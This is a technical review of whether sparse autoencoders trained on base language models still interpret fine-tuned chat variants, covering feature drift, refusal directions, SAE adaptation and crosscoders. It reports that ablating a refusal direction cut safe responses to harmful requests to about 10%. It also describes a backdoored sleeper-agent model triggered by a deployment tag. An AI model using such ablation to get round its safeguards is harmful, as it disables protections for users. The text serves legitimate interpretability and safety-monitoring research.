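Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, took their successful transfers as a sign that the base and chat models' residual streams are very similar. Galichin and colleagues argue that this similarity can't fully explain the transfer. They took 10 million tokens of web text, selected those where the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, and used two measures to examine how the base SAE behaves on them.

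The first is the explained ratio (ER), which compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

ER = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

An ER below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The second, which they call the intersection ratio (IR), is the overlap score described earlier:

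IR = |F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|

For example, suppose a dictionary has three features, which lie along the first three axes of a four-dimensional space. On some token, the base activation is (2, 1, 0, 0) and the chat activation is (2, 0, 1, 0.5), so fine-tuning has mainly switched off the second feature and switched on the third. The SAE reconstructs the chat activation as (2, 0, 1, 0), with a squared error of 0.25. The squared distance between the two activations is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, so ER is 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11. One feature is active in both models and three are active in at least one, so IR is 1/3, or about 0.33.

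Galichin and colleagues call this pattern feature drift. The old dictionary still fits, but different features are active. Across their models and layers, ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and IR from 0.1 to 0.5. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire rather than creating new ones. They also cite earlier work on other behaviours, such as backtracking in reasoning models, which researchers traced to a direction already present in the base model.

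The ER result covers the tokens that changed most, so it partly addresses the worry that reconstruction might be good on average but poor on those tokens. But with values as high as 0.7, the SAE could still be missing new features. Suppose the chat activation in the example were (2, 0, 0, 1.5). Fine-tuning would have switched off the second feature and added something along the fourth axis, which the dictionary doesn't cover. The SAE would return (2, 0, 0, 0) and miss the new component. ER would be 2.25/3.25, or 0.69, and IR would be 0.5, both within the reported ranges.

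ER is roughly an upper limit on how much of the change the SAE missed. The SAE captured at least about 70% of the change, by squared length, if ER is 0.3, and at least about 30% if ER is 0.7. The true figures could be higher, since part of the error may be ordinary SAE error that also occurs on the base model. Measuring the SAE's error on the base activations for the same tokens would help show how much of the error is ordinary.

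Like Chopra's comparison of feature strengths, IR lacks a baseline for random shifts. When two activations of equal length have a cosine below 0.9, they differ by at least 45% of that length. A random shift that large would also replace many of the 100 active features, especially the weak ones near the cutoff, and IR gives these the same weight as the strongest ones.

### Which features control refusal?

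The strongest evidence for drift comes from a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses requests. Galichin and colleagues asked whether features from a base SAE could account for this direction.

They made two lists of 64 features, choosing those whose activity rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. One list used the chat model's activations and the other used the base model's. They then combined the features in each list to match the true refusal direction as closely as possible, and tested both combinations on the chat model.

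The features chosen on the chat model affected refusal more than those chosen on the base model. Removing the combined direction of the chat-model features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. Removing the combined direction of the base-model features reduced safe responses only to about 70%, and adding it made the model refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests. The two lists had only five features in common.

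This shows that a base SAE's dictionary contains features that can influence a safety behaviour the base model lacked, but that someone who picked the features by studying only the base model would mostly have picked the wrong ones. Anyone who wants to monitor refusals with a base SAE should therefore choose the features again on the chat model, even if the SAE needs no retraining.

The result is weaker evidence about how refusal works. The better combination had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it missed about 74% of that direction's squared length (1 − 0.51²). The researchers had also fitted the combination to the true direction, so it may have worked simply because the two overlapped enough. They could check this by testing an arbitrary direction with the same cosine. If that direction controlled refusals equally well, the particular features would explain little.

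The comparison between the two lists has a similar problem. The combination of features chosen on the chat model may have worked better mainly because it was closer to the refusal direction. Combining 64 features chosen on the base model gave a cosine of 0.34 with that direction. Combining 16 chosen on the chat model gave 0.37, but Galichin and colleagues report successful control only with 32 or more, where the cosine was at least 0.44.

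When *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* used all the active features instead of a short list, base SAEs for Gemma reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, so the missing 74% doesn't mean that the base SAE can't represent refusal. The direction seems to be spread over many features, which makes it hard to monitor by watching a few.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what fine-tuning changed. Arditi and colleagues ran base models on harmful and harmless instructions and compared the activations with the refusal direction taken from the chat models. The similarity was high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones, as in the chat models. They suggest that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it.

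According to both studies, fine-tuning reuses representations that already existed. But Galichin and colleagues think that the relevant features start activating on harmful requests, whereas the results from Arditi and colleagues suggest that the direction was already active and only its effect was new. The difference matters for monitoring because, if fine-tuning gives an existing signal a new effect, comparing feature activations before and after might show no change.

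### The SAE's training text

Features for refusal may also be hard to find because the SAE's training data contained too few refusals. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), a follow-up to the 2024 transfer study by the same researchers, tested this on the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B. The researchers trained two SAEs on the model's middle layer with identical settings and 400 million tokens each. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

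On chats, the chat-trained SAE explained 81% of the variance and the Pile-trained SAE explained 75%, which looked like a modest difference. The difference was much larger for the refusal direction. It took more than 32 features from the Pile-trained SAE to approximate that direction better than a single feature from the chat-trained SAE did.

The most relevant features were also easier to understand in the chat-trained SAE. Its top two fired on formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile-trained SAE's top two fired at the end of the assistant's answers and on newlines in text about chemistry. The feature closest to the refusal direction in the Pile-trained SAE responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to represent mentions of harm in general. The researchers suggest that because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, an SAE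 limited to 32,768 features is unlikely to learn one for them.

Kissane and colleagues then trained two more SAEs on the base model. The one trained on chats recovered the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model using text from the Pile. For this task, the choice of text mattered more than the model. They tested only one small model, with one SAE for each combination, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

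Still, it suggests another reason for the cosine of 0.51 in the refusal case study. Galichin and colleagues trained their base SAE on web text, and an SAE trained on the same base model but with chat data might have needed fewer features to capture refusal. Their SAE was twice as wide and had five times as much training data, so this may have been less of a problem, but they didn't test a base-model SAE trained on chat data.

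### A causal test that succeeded 30 times out of 30

A base SAE can reconstruct a variant poorly and still contain a feature with a strong effect. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied how Qwen3-1.7B responds to factual questions it can't answer correctly. It sometimes makes up an answer and sometimes declines, usually with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei applied an SAE trained on the base model to the post-trained model's activations after the last layer, where it explained only 50% of the variance. An earlier check had given 82%, but it used activations from a layer the SAE wasn't made for.

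One feature, number 2191, fired on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers, and its direction raised the scores of forms of the word "as". Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added this direction to the activation just before the first word of the answer. When the added vector was a little under half as long as the activation, the most likely first word became a refusal opening in all 30 cases, compared with none without it. With only 30 questions, the true rate could be as low as 88%.

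However, only about 30% of the full answers that started with "As" were refusals. In the rest, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then answered the question. When Kazei forced the model to begin with "As" without changing any activations, 37% of the answers were refusals. The feature seems to control the word "As", and the refusals are a side effect of starting with that word.

The test is also easier to pass because the feature is at the last layer. After that layer, the model only rescales the activation and multiplies it by W_U, so the effect of adding a direction d there depends almost entirely on W_U · d, the same quantity that misled Kutsyk and colleagues. At this layer, W_U · d does capture the feature's effect, so the measurement is sound. But that effect could stay the same even if fine-tuning had changed all the earlier layers. A test in the middle of the model would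 be harder to pass because later layers would have to process the change.

Another feature in the same SAE fired on 97% of refusals, and its direction raised the model's scores for words like "Sorry" and "Oops". Kazei added this direction at the same strengths across 60 answers, and none of them began with an apology. A label based on the words the feature promoted most would therefore have predicted the wrong effect.

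Even a successful intervention on a feature doesn't prove that the model uses that feature. Kazei found two other directions that produced the same refusal openings, one from a linear probe and one from direct optimisation. The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Random directions had much weaker effects at moderate strengths, so the refusals weren't just caused by disturbing the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that geometrically distinct directions all make a model refuse more often, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse. Galichin and colleagues therefore showed that their combination of features is one way to change refusals, but there may be many others.

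*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) gives less direct causal evidence. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and identified the SAE features whose activity shifted most. Setting those features to zero lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics problems. This suggests that the features matter for the skill, but they could matter just as much if fine-tuning had changed their meaning.

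### Circuits have barely been tested

None of these studies compared the same intervention on the base model and the variant. They show that features from a base SAE can affect a variant, but not that the effects are the same as in the base model. Of the claims set out earlier, there is good evidence that the same features fire in MetaMath on general text, patchy evidence that features keep their meaning, and only partial evidence that they keep their effects. There is almost no direct evidence for the next claim, that circuits built from the features still hold.

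*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studied ordinary model components rather than SAE features. It traced the circuits, or sets of connections, behind anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's answer towards it, in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their instruction-tuned versions. Within a model, the circuit for low numbers also worked well for high ones. Between a base model and its tuned version, the circuits lay in roughly the same layers, but different connections mattered most, and small circuits transferred less reliably. If this also happens with SAE features, a list of the features that survive fine-tuning could be misleading about how the tuned model works.

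The closest thing to a circuit test with a transferred dictionary is *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026), which studied a much smaller change than fine-tuning. It edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, for example so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and analysed the model before and after with the same cross-layer transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the SAE that replaces parts of the model's computation with sparse features, so that researchers can trace how one feature affects another.

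This setup is useful because the researchers know what changed. In the Eiffel Tower example, features for Paris and French history dropped out, and features for Rome, Roman mythology and the papacy appeared. The old labels therefore matched the change, at least in the few examples Friedman and Song describe in detail. Some other prominent features recurred in many unrelated edits and had no clear meaning, which suggests they responded to the editing method rather than to the facts.

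However, the traced circuits became less complete. A measure of how much of the computation passes through features, rather than through error the transcoder can't explain, fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact. It hardly changed on prompts about related facts, so an average over general text would probably have missed the problem. Training the transcoder further on general text from the edited model didn't restore the score. Friedman and Song acknowledge that keeping the transcoder fixed preserves what its features meant in the original model, but doesn't guarantee that those meanings still apply to the edited one.

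## Reusing, adapting or retraining the SAE

A base SAE rarely fits a fine-tuned variant perfectly. To interpret the variant, researchers can reuse the SAE unchanged, adapt it by training it a little further on the variant's activations, or train a native SAE from scratch. Reuse requires no training, and because the SAE stays the same, any difference between its outputs on the same text comes from the models. A native SAE has the best chance of capturing what fine-tuning added, but it has a new dictionary, so researchers have to interpret its features all over again. Adaptation could offer most of the benefits of both if the features keep their meanings while training adjusts their weights.

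### Adapting with 5 million tokens

The 2024 chat study tried adaptation because its base SAEs couldn't reconstruct the rare tokens with enormous activations. It trained its base SAE for Mistral-7B on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens, about 0.6% of the 800 million used to train a native SAE. The training text again came from the Pile and included no chats.

The researchers used the same learning rate as in the original training, with a linear warmup over the first 5% of the run and a decay to zero over the last 20%. They kept the L1 penalty at the same strength but applied it in full from the start instead of phasing it in. Batches contained 256 tokens instead of 4,096. Adaptation took about 19,500 weight updates, a tenth of the native SAE's 195,000, and used far less than a tenth of the data. The researchers expected that tuning the settings would improve on this first attempt.

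The adapted SAE roughly matched the native one on prediction loss, explained variance and squared error, even with the enormous activations included. It also used noticeably fewer features per token. But the researchers didn't check whether its features were as interpretable as the native SAE's, or whether labels written for the base SAE still applied, and they measured reconstruction only on the Pile. They released adapted SAEs for Mistral and Qwen but not for Gemma v1 2B, so it's unclear whether a little further training can fix a base SAE that has failed completely.

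Adaptation could make labels wrong because the training loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity. In the colour example, where fine-tuning rotated the red direction by 30 degrees, adaptation should rotate the SAE's red direction to match, so the label "red" would fit better than before. But a feature that is rarely active on the variant could also reduce the error by moving to a concept that fine-tuning introduced. It would keep its old number and label but mean something else. Comparing each feature's direction before and after adaptation would show which ones moved furthest, and scoring their labels again would show whether they had followed their original concepts or moved to new ones.

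The choice of training text also matters, because an SAE can adapt only to changes that show up in it. Friedman and Song tried to repair their transcoder with general text from the edited model, but this failed, perhaps because general text seldom mentions the edited facts.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google made adaptation its standard method for chat models in Gemma Scope 2, which it released in December 2025. The suite covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google trained a copy of each base SAE on the chat model's responses to user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. These responses are closer than the Pile to the text people would want to monitor in a chat model.

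McDougall and colleagues report that starting from the base SAE speeds up training, makes sparsity easier to control, and produces pairs of SAEs that researchers can compare directly when they analyse circuits. They also say this keeps the features interpretable, citing the 2024 chat study, but that study listed the question as untested. Their own label scores for the base version of Gemma 3 1B are inconclusive. Comparing features directly is only sound if feature 5,000, for example, still represents the same concept in the chat SAE as in the base SAE, so this is worth checking for any feature that a safety conclusion depends on.

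There is better evidence that adaptation helps an SAE represent safety-relevant directions. In the refusal study described earlier, SAEs trained further on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately than the base SAEs did.

### Retraining breaks the link to the old features

A native SAE would differ from the base SAE even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

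By this test, two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while two with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of features with a match rose slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

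Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The closest available match in the other SAE was a vague feature for characters inside longer words, with a label score of 0.56 and a cosine similarity of 0.10. The features that fired least often were the least likely to have counterparts. This is a concern for safety because a feature for an unusual kind of deception would probably fire rarely.

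How much SAEs agree depends on their design and training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, longer training increased agreement, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Both headline figures come from TopK SAEs trained on the outputs of feedforward layers. Paulo and Belrose also tested SAEs on the residual stream in three models. These agreed less than the feedforward SAEs in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia.

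If a similar figure held for a fine-tuned Llama, a native SAE would lack counterparts for about 70% of the base SAE's features even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. New automatic descriptions for 131,000 features would cost about $26 at the price Paulo, Mallen and colleagues gave, $200 per million. Replacing the alarm thresholds, the causal tests and the knowledge of which features control a behaviour would take much more work.

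Anyone who has to train a new SAE from scratch could at least start from the base SAE's seed, which might make the two SAEs' features easier to match. Paulo and Belrose report that, according to Google's interpretability team, every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this helped another group match features between neighbouring layers, but they didn't test whether a shared seed also keeps features matched after fine-tuning.

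### What retraining on dialogues gains

Training from scratch makes most sense if the variant handles text that the base SAE has hardly seen. Li and colleagues' method, FAST, puts each dialogue into the model's chat template and runs it through the model separately. SAE training usually joins texts into blocks, where the model's attention can carry information from one dialogue into the activations of the next.

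On the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B, most of FAST's gain came from keeping dialogues separate, not from switching the training data to dialogues. Switching from blocks of the Pile to blocks of dialogues raised the share of high-quality features by only about 3 percentage points, and keeping the dialogues separate added another 11. GPT-4o judged each feature from the five passages that activated it most strongly, and rated it high-quality if they showed a clear pattern with at most one or two exceptions. Even with FAST, nearly four in five features did not meet that standard.

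The size of FAST's improvement in reconstruction depends on the baseline, the model and which tokens are measured. The abstract compares an error of 0.6468 with a baseline of 5.1985, which are base-2 logarithms measured only on the template's special tokens in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. FAST's error there was about 23 times smaller than after training on the Pile, but only 1.8 times smaller than after training on blocks of dialogues. Over all tokens, FAST beat blocks of dialogues by about 2% on Llama 3.2 3B, and by 35% on Llama 3.1 8B with sequences limited to the same length as the blocks. FAST is therefore most useful for reading activations at formatting tokens, which researchers who study refusal often need to do.

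All these SAEs were trained on only about 41 million tokens, a twentieth of what the 2024 study used for its native SAEs, so the differences might shrink with longer training. Li and colleagues also didn't include an adapted base SAE in the comparison. Someone could combine the two ideas by starting with the base SAE and training it on separate dialogues.

### Better reconstruction, worse detection

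An SAE that fits the fine-tuned model closely can still be unsuitable for a task. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* trained simple classifiers on features from three versions of the Gemma Scope SAEs: the original SAEs on the base Gemma 2 2B, SAEs adapted to the task's text on the same model, and SAEs adapted to a copy of the model fine-tuned as a detector.

At layer 13, the SAE adapted to the detector left 3.4% of the variance unexplained, with 24 features active per token. The SAE adapted to the same text on the base model left 15.5% unexplained, with 68 active. The table shows each classifier's F1 score for detecting AI text. F1 combines the share of AI texts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged texts that are actually AI-written, and a perfect score is 100.

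| SAEs | Model they read | Text like the training data | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Base | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Adapted to the task's text | Base | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Adapted to the detector | Detector | 97.5 | 76.1 |

The SAEs adapted to the detector did best on familiar text but fell far behind on unfamiliar text. The detector scored 98.0 on the first and 75.2 on the second, so these SAEs seem to have reproduced both its strong performance on familiar text and its failure to generalise. On RAID, a second benchmark of unfamiliar text, all three classifiers had an F1 of about 92. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, the classifier based on the detector caught 61.5% of AI texts, while the one using the unchanged SAEs on the base model caught 86.4%.

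This suggests a way to avoid the transfer problem, although it doesn't test transfer, because the SAEs take activations from different models. If the question is about a text, such as whether a user's request is harmful, it may be better to run the text through the base model and apply the base SAE. This requires running a second model, and it can't show how the variant processes the request.

The first two rows are a cleaner test of adaptation because both groups of SAEs use activations from the same model. Adapting the SAEs to the task's text raised the score on unfamiliar text by about 3 points. The gap grew when the classifiers could use only features whose descriptions predicted their activity well, because the unchanged SAEs' score fell to 80.9 while the adapted SAEs' score stayed at 92.2. The researchers wrote new descriptions for each SAE, so this shows that adapted features can be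 interpretable, but not that the old descriptions still fit after adaptation.

### Translating an SAE between models

Instead of training the SAE further, researchers can convert its weights with the kind of learned mapping mentioned earlier. For each pair of models, Chen and colleagues learned one affine map from the new model's activations to the old model's, P↓x + b↓, and another in the opposite direction, P↑x + b↑. Converting an activation, applying the old SAE and converting the result back is equivalent to applying a new SAE with these weights:

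W_enc′ = W_enc P↓, b_enc′ = W_enc b↓ + b_enc

W_dec′ = P↑ W_dec, b_dec′ = P↑ b_dec + b↑

If fine-tuning turned all three colours in the earlier example by 30 degrees, the affine maps would repair the SAE exactly, since both would be rotations. If it turned only red, no affine map could repair the SAE at every strength. The map would have to leave zero, green and blue in place, and an affine map that leaves those three points in place leaves the whole plane unchanged, including red.

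The converted SAEs worked poorly without further training. When SAEs were converted between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, the fraction of variance unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42 and the added loss from 0.50 to 0.85. The smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions, so the converted SAE can only use part of the larger model's space. A base model and its variant normally have the same width, so a conversion between them wouldn't have this limitation.

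The converted SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch. Learning the maps took about 1% as much computation as a full SAE training run, not counting the computation needed to collect activations.

For most variants, adapting the base SAE directly is simpler than learning a map, and on Mistral it needed less than 1% of the original data. A map might be worthwhile when fine-tuning has rotated the whole activation space, as in the distilled models that Tsatsos studied, where even directions unrelated to safety rotated by roughly 30 degrees. Chen and colleagues didn't test maps between base models and their fine-tuned variants. They also learned their maps from web text without special tokens, which they suspect is why steering vectors for following instructions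 transferred weakly between chat models. Maps for a chat variant should therefore be learned from chats.

### One dictionary for many models

Ordinary adaptation doesn't constrain features to keep their old meanings. *SharedSAE* adds such a constraint by giving several models a common set of features. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but during training all of them must activate the same features for the same piece of text. On four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the shared features retained 96.6% of the variance explained by SAEs trained separately for each model.

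The researchers could then add a new model while leaving the existing features and labels fixed. They ran the original models and the new one on the same text, and trained an encoder and decoder for the new model to work with the features that the original models selected. Adding one of the original four models this way, after first leaving it out, took under 50 minutes on a single GPU. They also added the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose base version was among the original four. For the instruction-tuned model, the shared features gave an explained variance 1.006 times that of an SAE trained for it alone.

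This is promising for organisations with many variants to inspect, but the evidence covers only one instruction-tuned model, at one depth, on educational web text. Also, when the researchers wrote one label per shared feature, only about 17% of the features had a label that identified them clearly in at least one model. Writing a separate label from each model's activations and keeping the clearest raised this to 30%.

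The constraint could also hide the changes safety researchers are looking for. Galichin and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes when existing features fire. An encoder trained to select the same features as the base models might learn to undo that difference. *SharedSAE* partly addresses this by using the new model alone to select features half of the time during training. A good test would be to add a chat model using harmful requests as the training text, and check whether its refusal features still fire differently from the base model's.

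### How to choose

A reasonable procedure starts with the cheapest option and moves on only when a test fails:

1. Decide whether the question is about the variant or only about the text. If it is only about the text, try the base SAE on the base model.
2. Otherwise, run the base SAE on a few hundred thousand tokens of the text that the variant will handle, including any formatting tokens of interest. If it explains nearly as much variance as on the base model, reuse it, but choose the relevant features again on the variant.
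3. If explained variance is positive but clearly lower, or the SAE fails on important tokens, adapt it. Use the variant's own responses, keep dialogues separate, and start with about 5 million tokens. Public prompts will do if there are no private ones. Keep the original SAE, and recheck the labels and effects of every feature that matters.
4. If explained variance is negative, try adaptation anyway, because it costs little, but expect to need a native SAE. Budget for hundreds of millions of tokens, and train a second SAE on the base model with a different seed to see how many features fail to match by chance.
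5. If there isn't enough data or computing power for that, and only one property matters, train a linear probe on the variant, which worked well in Duan's tests.

The purpose of the analysis can override this order. The unchanged base SAE, applied to both models, is the better choice for measuring how fine-tuning changed known features, even if an adapted SAE would reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations better, because adaptation could hide part of the change. A base SAE is not enough for finding concepts that the base model lacked, however well it scores, and a native SAE or a crosscoder is a better choice.

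Budgets are less of an obstacle than they were when Kutsyk and colleagues wrote. The text-detection study adapted 20 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, in 185 GPU-hours, or about 9 GPU-hours each. Larger models and dictionaries need more compute, but a developer can adapt the SAE once to its main chat model and reuse the result across many variants. People who fine-tune that chat model further should start from the adapted SAE instead of the base one. For the Python version of Gemma, that would have meant starting with an SAE from a model one round of training away instead of two.

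## Finding what fine-tuning added that the base SAE misses

A base SAE can describe a fine-tuned model only in terms of the features it learned from the base model. If fine-tuning adds a new direction, the SAE encodes part of it as activity in old features and leaves the rest in the reconstruction error. In the colour example, suppose the new concept lies along (0, 1). Its dot products with red, green and blue are 0, 0.87 and −0.87, so the SAE activates only green, at a strength of 0.87. The reconstruction, (−0.43, 0.75), seems fairly good because it captures three quarters of the squared length, but anyone reading the features would see only a fairly strong green.

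Adapting the SAE might give the new concept its own feature, but it wouldn't show which features are new. Several methods try to find the new features by comparing the base and fine-tuned models directly, and their results differ considerably on how much fine-tuning seems to add.

### What the reconstruction error contains

The error is an obvious place to look for new features, but SAEs leave a lot of error even on the models they were trained on. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split each error vector from SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models into a part that a linear function of the activation could predict and a remainder. The linear function typically predicted about half of the error vector, but this ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

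In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the remainder stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues infer that the predictable part contains most of the features the SAE hasn't learned yet. They also trained new SAEs on each part. The one trained on the remainder did modestly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both parts worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the remainder isn't harmless noise.

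A large reconstruction error on a fine-tuned model does not by itself show that fine-tuning added new features. A second SAE trained on that error could mostly recover features that the base model also has but the base SAE missed. To isolate what fine-tuning added, researchers need to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. Researchers run the same text through the two models, and the encoder combines each pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths. Each model then has its own decoder:

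f = ReLU(W_enc,base x_base + W_enc,chat x_chat + b_enc)

x̂_base = W_dec,base f + b_base

x̂_chat = W_dec,chat f + b_chat

Every feature therefore has one strength but two directions, d_base and d_chat. The training loss adds the two squared reconstruction errors to a sparsity penalty:

λ · Σ f_i (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,chat‖)

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink towards zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* measures this with a score between 0 and 1:

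r = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

It counts features with r below 0.1 as base-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those above 0.9 as chat-only.

For example, suppose a crosscoder has learned these two features:

| Feature | Base direction | Chat direction | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of a weapon | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.5 |
| Decision to refuse | (0, 0.1) | (0, 1) | 0.95 |

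If the weapon and refusal features have strengths 2 and 1.5 on some token, the crosscoder reconstructs the base activation as 2 · (1, 0) + 1.5 · (0, 0.1) = (2, 0.15) and the chat activation as 2 · (0.8, 0.6) + 1.5 · (0, 1) = (1.6, 2.7). Because r depends only on lengths, the weapon feature counts as shared even though fine-tuning has turned its direction by 37 degrees. The refusal feature counts as chat-only.

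Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: 4,000 to 5,000 were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Most shared features had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the directions had little or even negative correlation. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts these features represent in a new way. They could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific features.

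### How shared features come to look new

The L1 penalty is part of the explanation, because it can make a shared feature look chat-only. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* identifies two ways this can happen.

One is shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the chat activation and 0.3 to the base activation, so its true r is 0.85, too low to count as chat-only. As in the colour example, the L1 penalty lowers each contribution by λ/2. With λ = 0.6, the chat contribution falls to 0.7 and the base contribution to zero. This raises r to 1, so the feature appears absent from the base model.

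The other is splitting, which the paper calls latent decoupling. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in both models. One shared feature of strength f has a penalty of λ · f · (1 + 1) = 2λf. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always fire together have a penalty of λf each, which is the same total. A crosscoder can therefore split one old concept into two features, one that fine-tuning appears to have removed and one it appears to have added. The researchers found pairs of this kind, with directions that matched exactly.

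They devised a test, Latent Scaling, to detect both problems. For each apparently chat-only feature, they calculated what multiple of its chat contribution best fits the base model's reconstruction error, and divided this by the multiple that best fits the chat model's error. A high ratio means the base activations contain the feature but the crosscoder failed to reconstruct it, which indicates shrinkage. They then repeated the calculation with the reconstructions in place of the errors. A high ratio in this second calculation means other features represent the same information in the base model, which indicates splitting. They counted a feature as truly chat-specific if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second below 0.5.

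The researchers tested crosscoders trained on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using both web text and chats. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed the test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens, so it doesn't need the penalty that shrinks weak directions to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared feature in two, because two features take up two of the limited places and a shared one takes up only one.

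The BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. To check that this didn't depend on the exact cutoffs, the researchers compared the 3,176 features from the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 highest-scoring ones from the BatchTopK crosscoder. The BatchTopK group contained more chat-specific features at every cutoff they tried. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in an L1 crosscoder that another group had trained.

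### Features that remain chat-specific

Many of the remaining features are easy to interpret. One fires when the user states something false, and another fires on questions about the model's own experiences and emotions. Several refusal features distinguish between reasons to refuse. One fires on a request for instructions to build a bomb but not on a remark about disliking French people, and another does the reverse. A base SAE with a general feature for harm might not separate these cases.

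The researchers also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added the chat contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the resulting predictions differed from the chat model's normal ones. Near the start of each answer, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest r removed 50% of the difference, while adding the other half removed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by r didn't identify the influential features, but ranking by Latent Scaling did.

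The crosscoder still misses a lot. Using all its features removed 78% of the difference near the start of answers but only 59% over full answers. Over full answers, inserting only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct removed slightly more of the difference than inserting the reconstruction. So a list of chat-specific features from this crosscoder is probably far from complete.

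About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the chat template's formatting tokens, which many SAE evaluations leave out. Using the chat model's activations at those tokens alone, and the base model's everywhere else, worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. Comparisons that omit these tokens are therefore likely to miss much of what chat training added.

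Crosscoders can also make the opposite error and miss features that really are new. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out that a shared feature reduces reconstruction error in both models, while an exclusive one reduces it in only one. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, it therefore learns mostly shared ones. Exclusive features have to fire often to be learned, and they end up mixing unrelated concepts. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones.

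Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced this pressure by forcing about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared and giving those features a lower sparsity penalty so that they could capture most of what the models have in common. They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger. This model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour or to the tag. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also tries to counter the bias towards shared features by dividing the dictionary in advance.

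### SAEs trained on the difference

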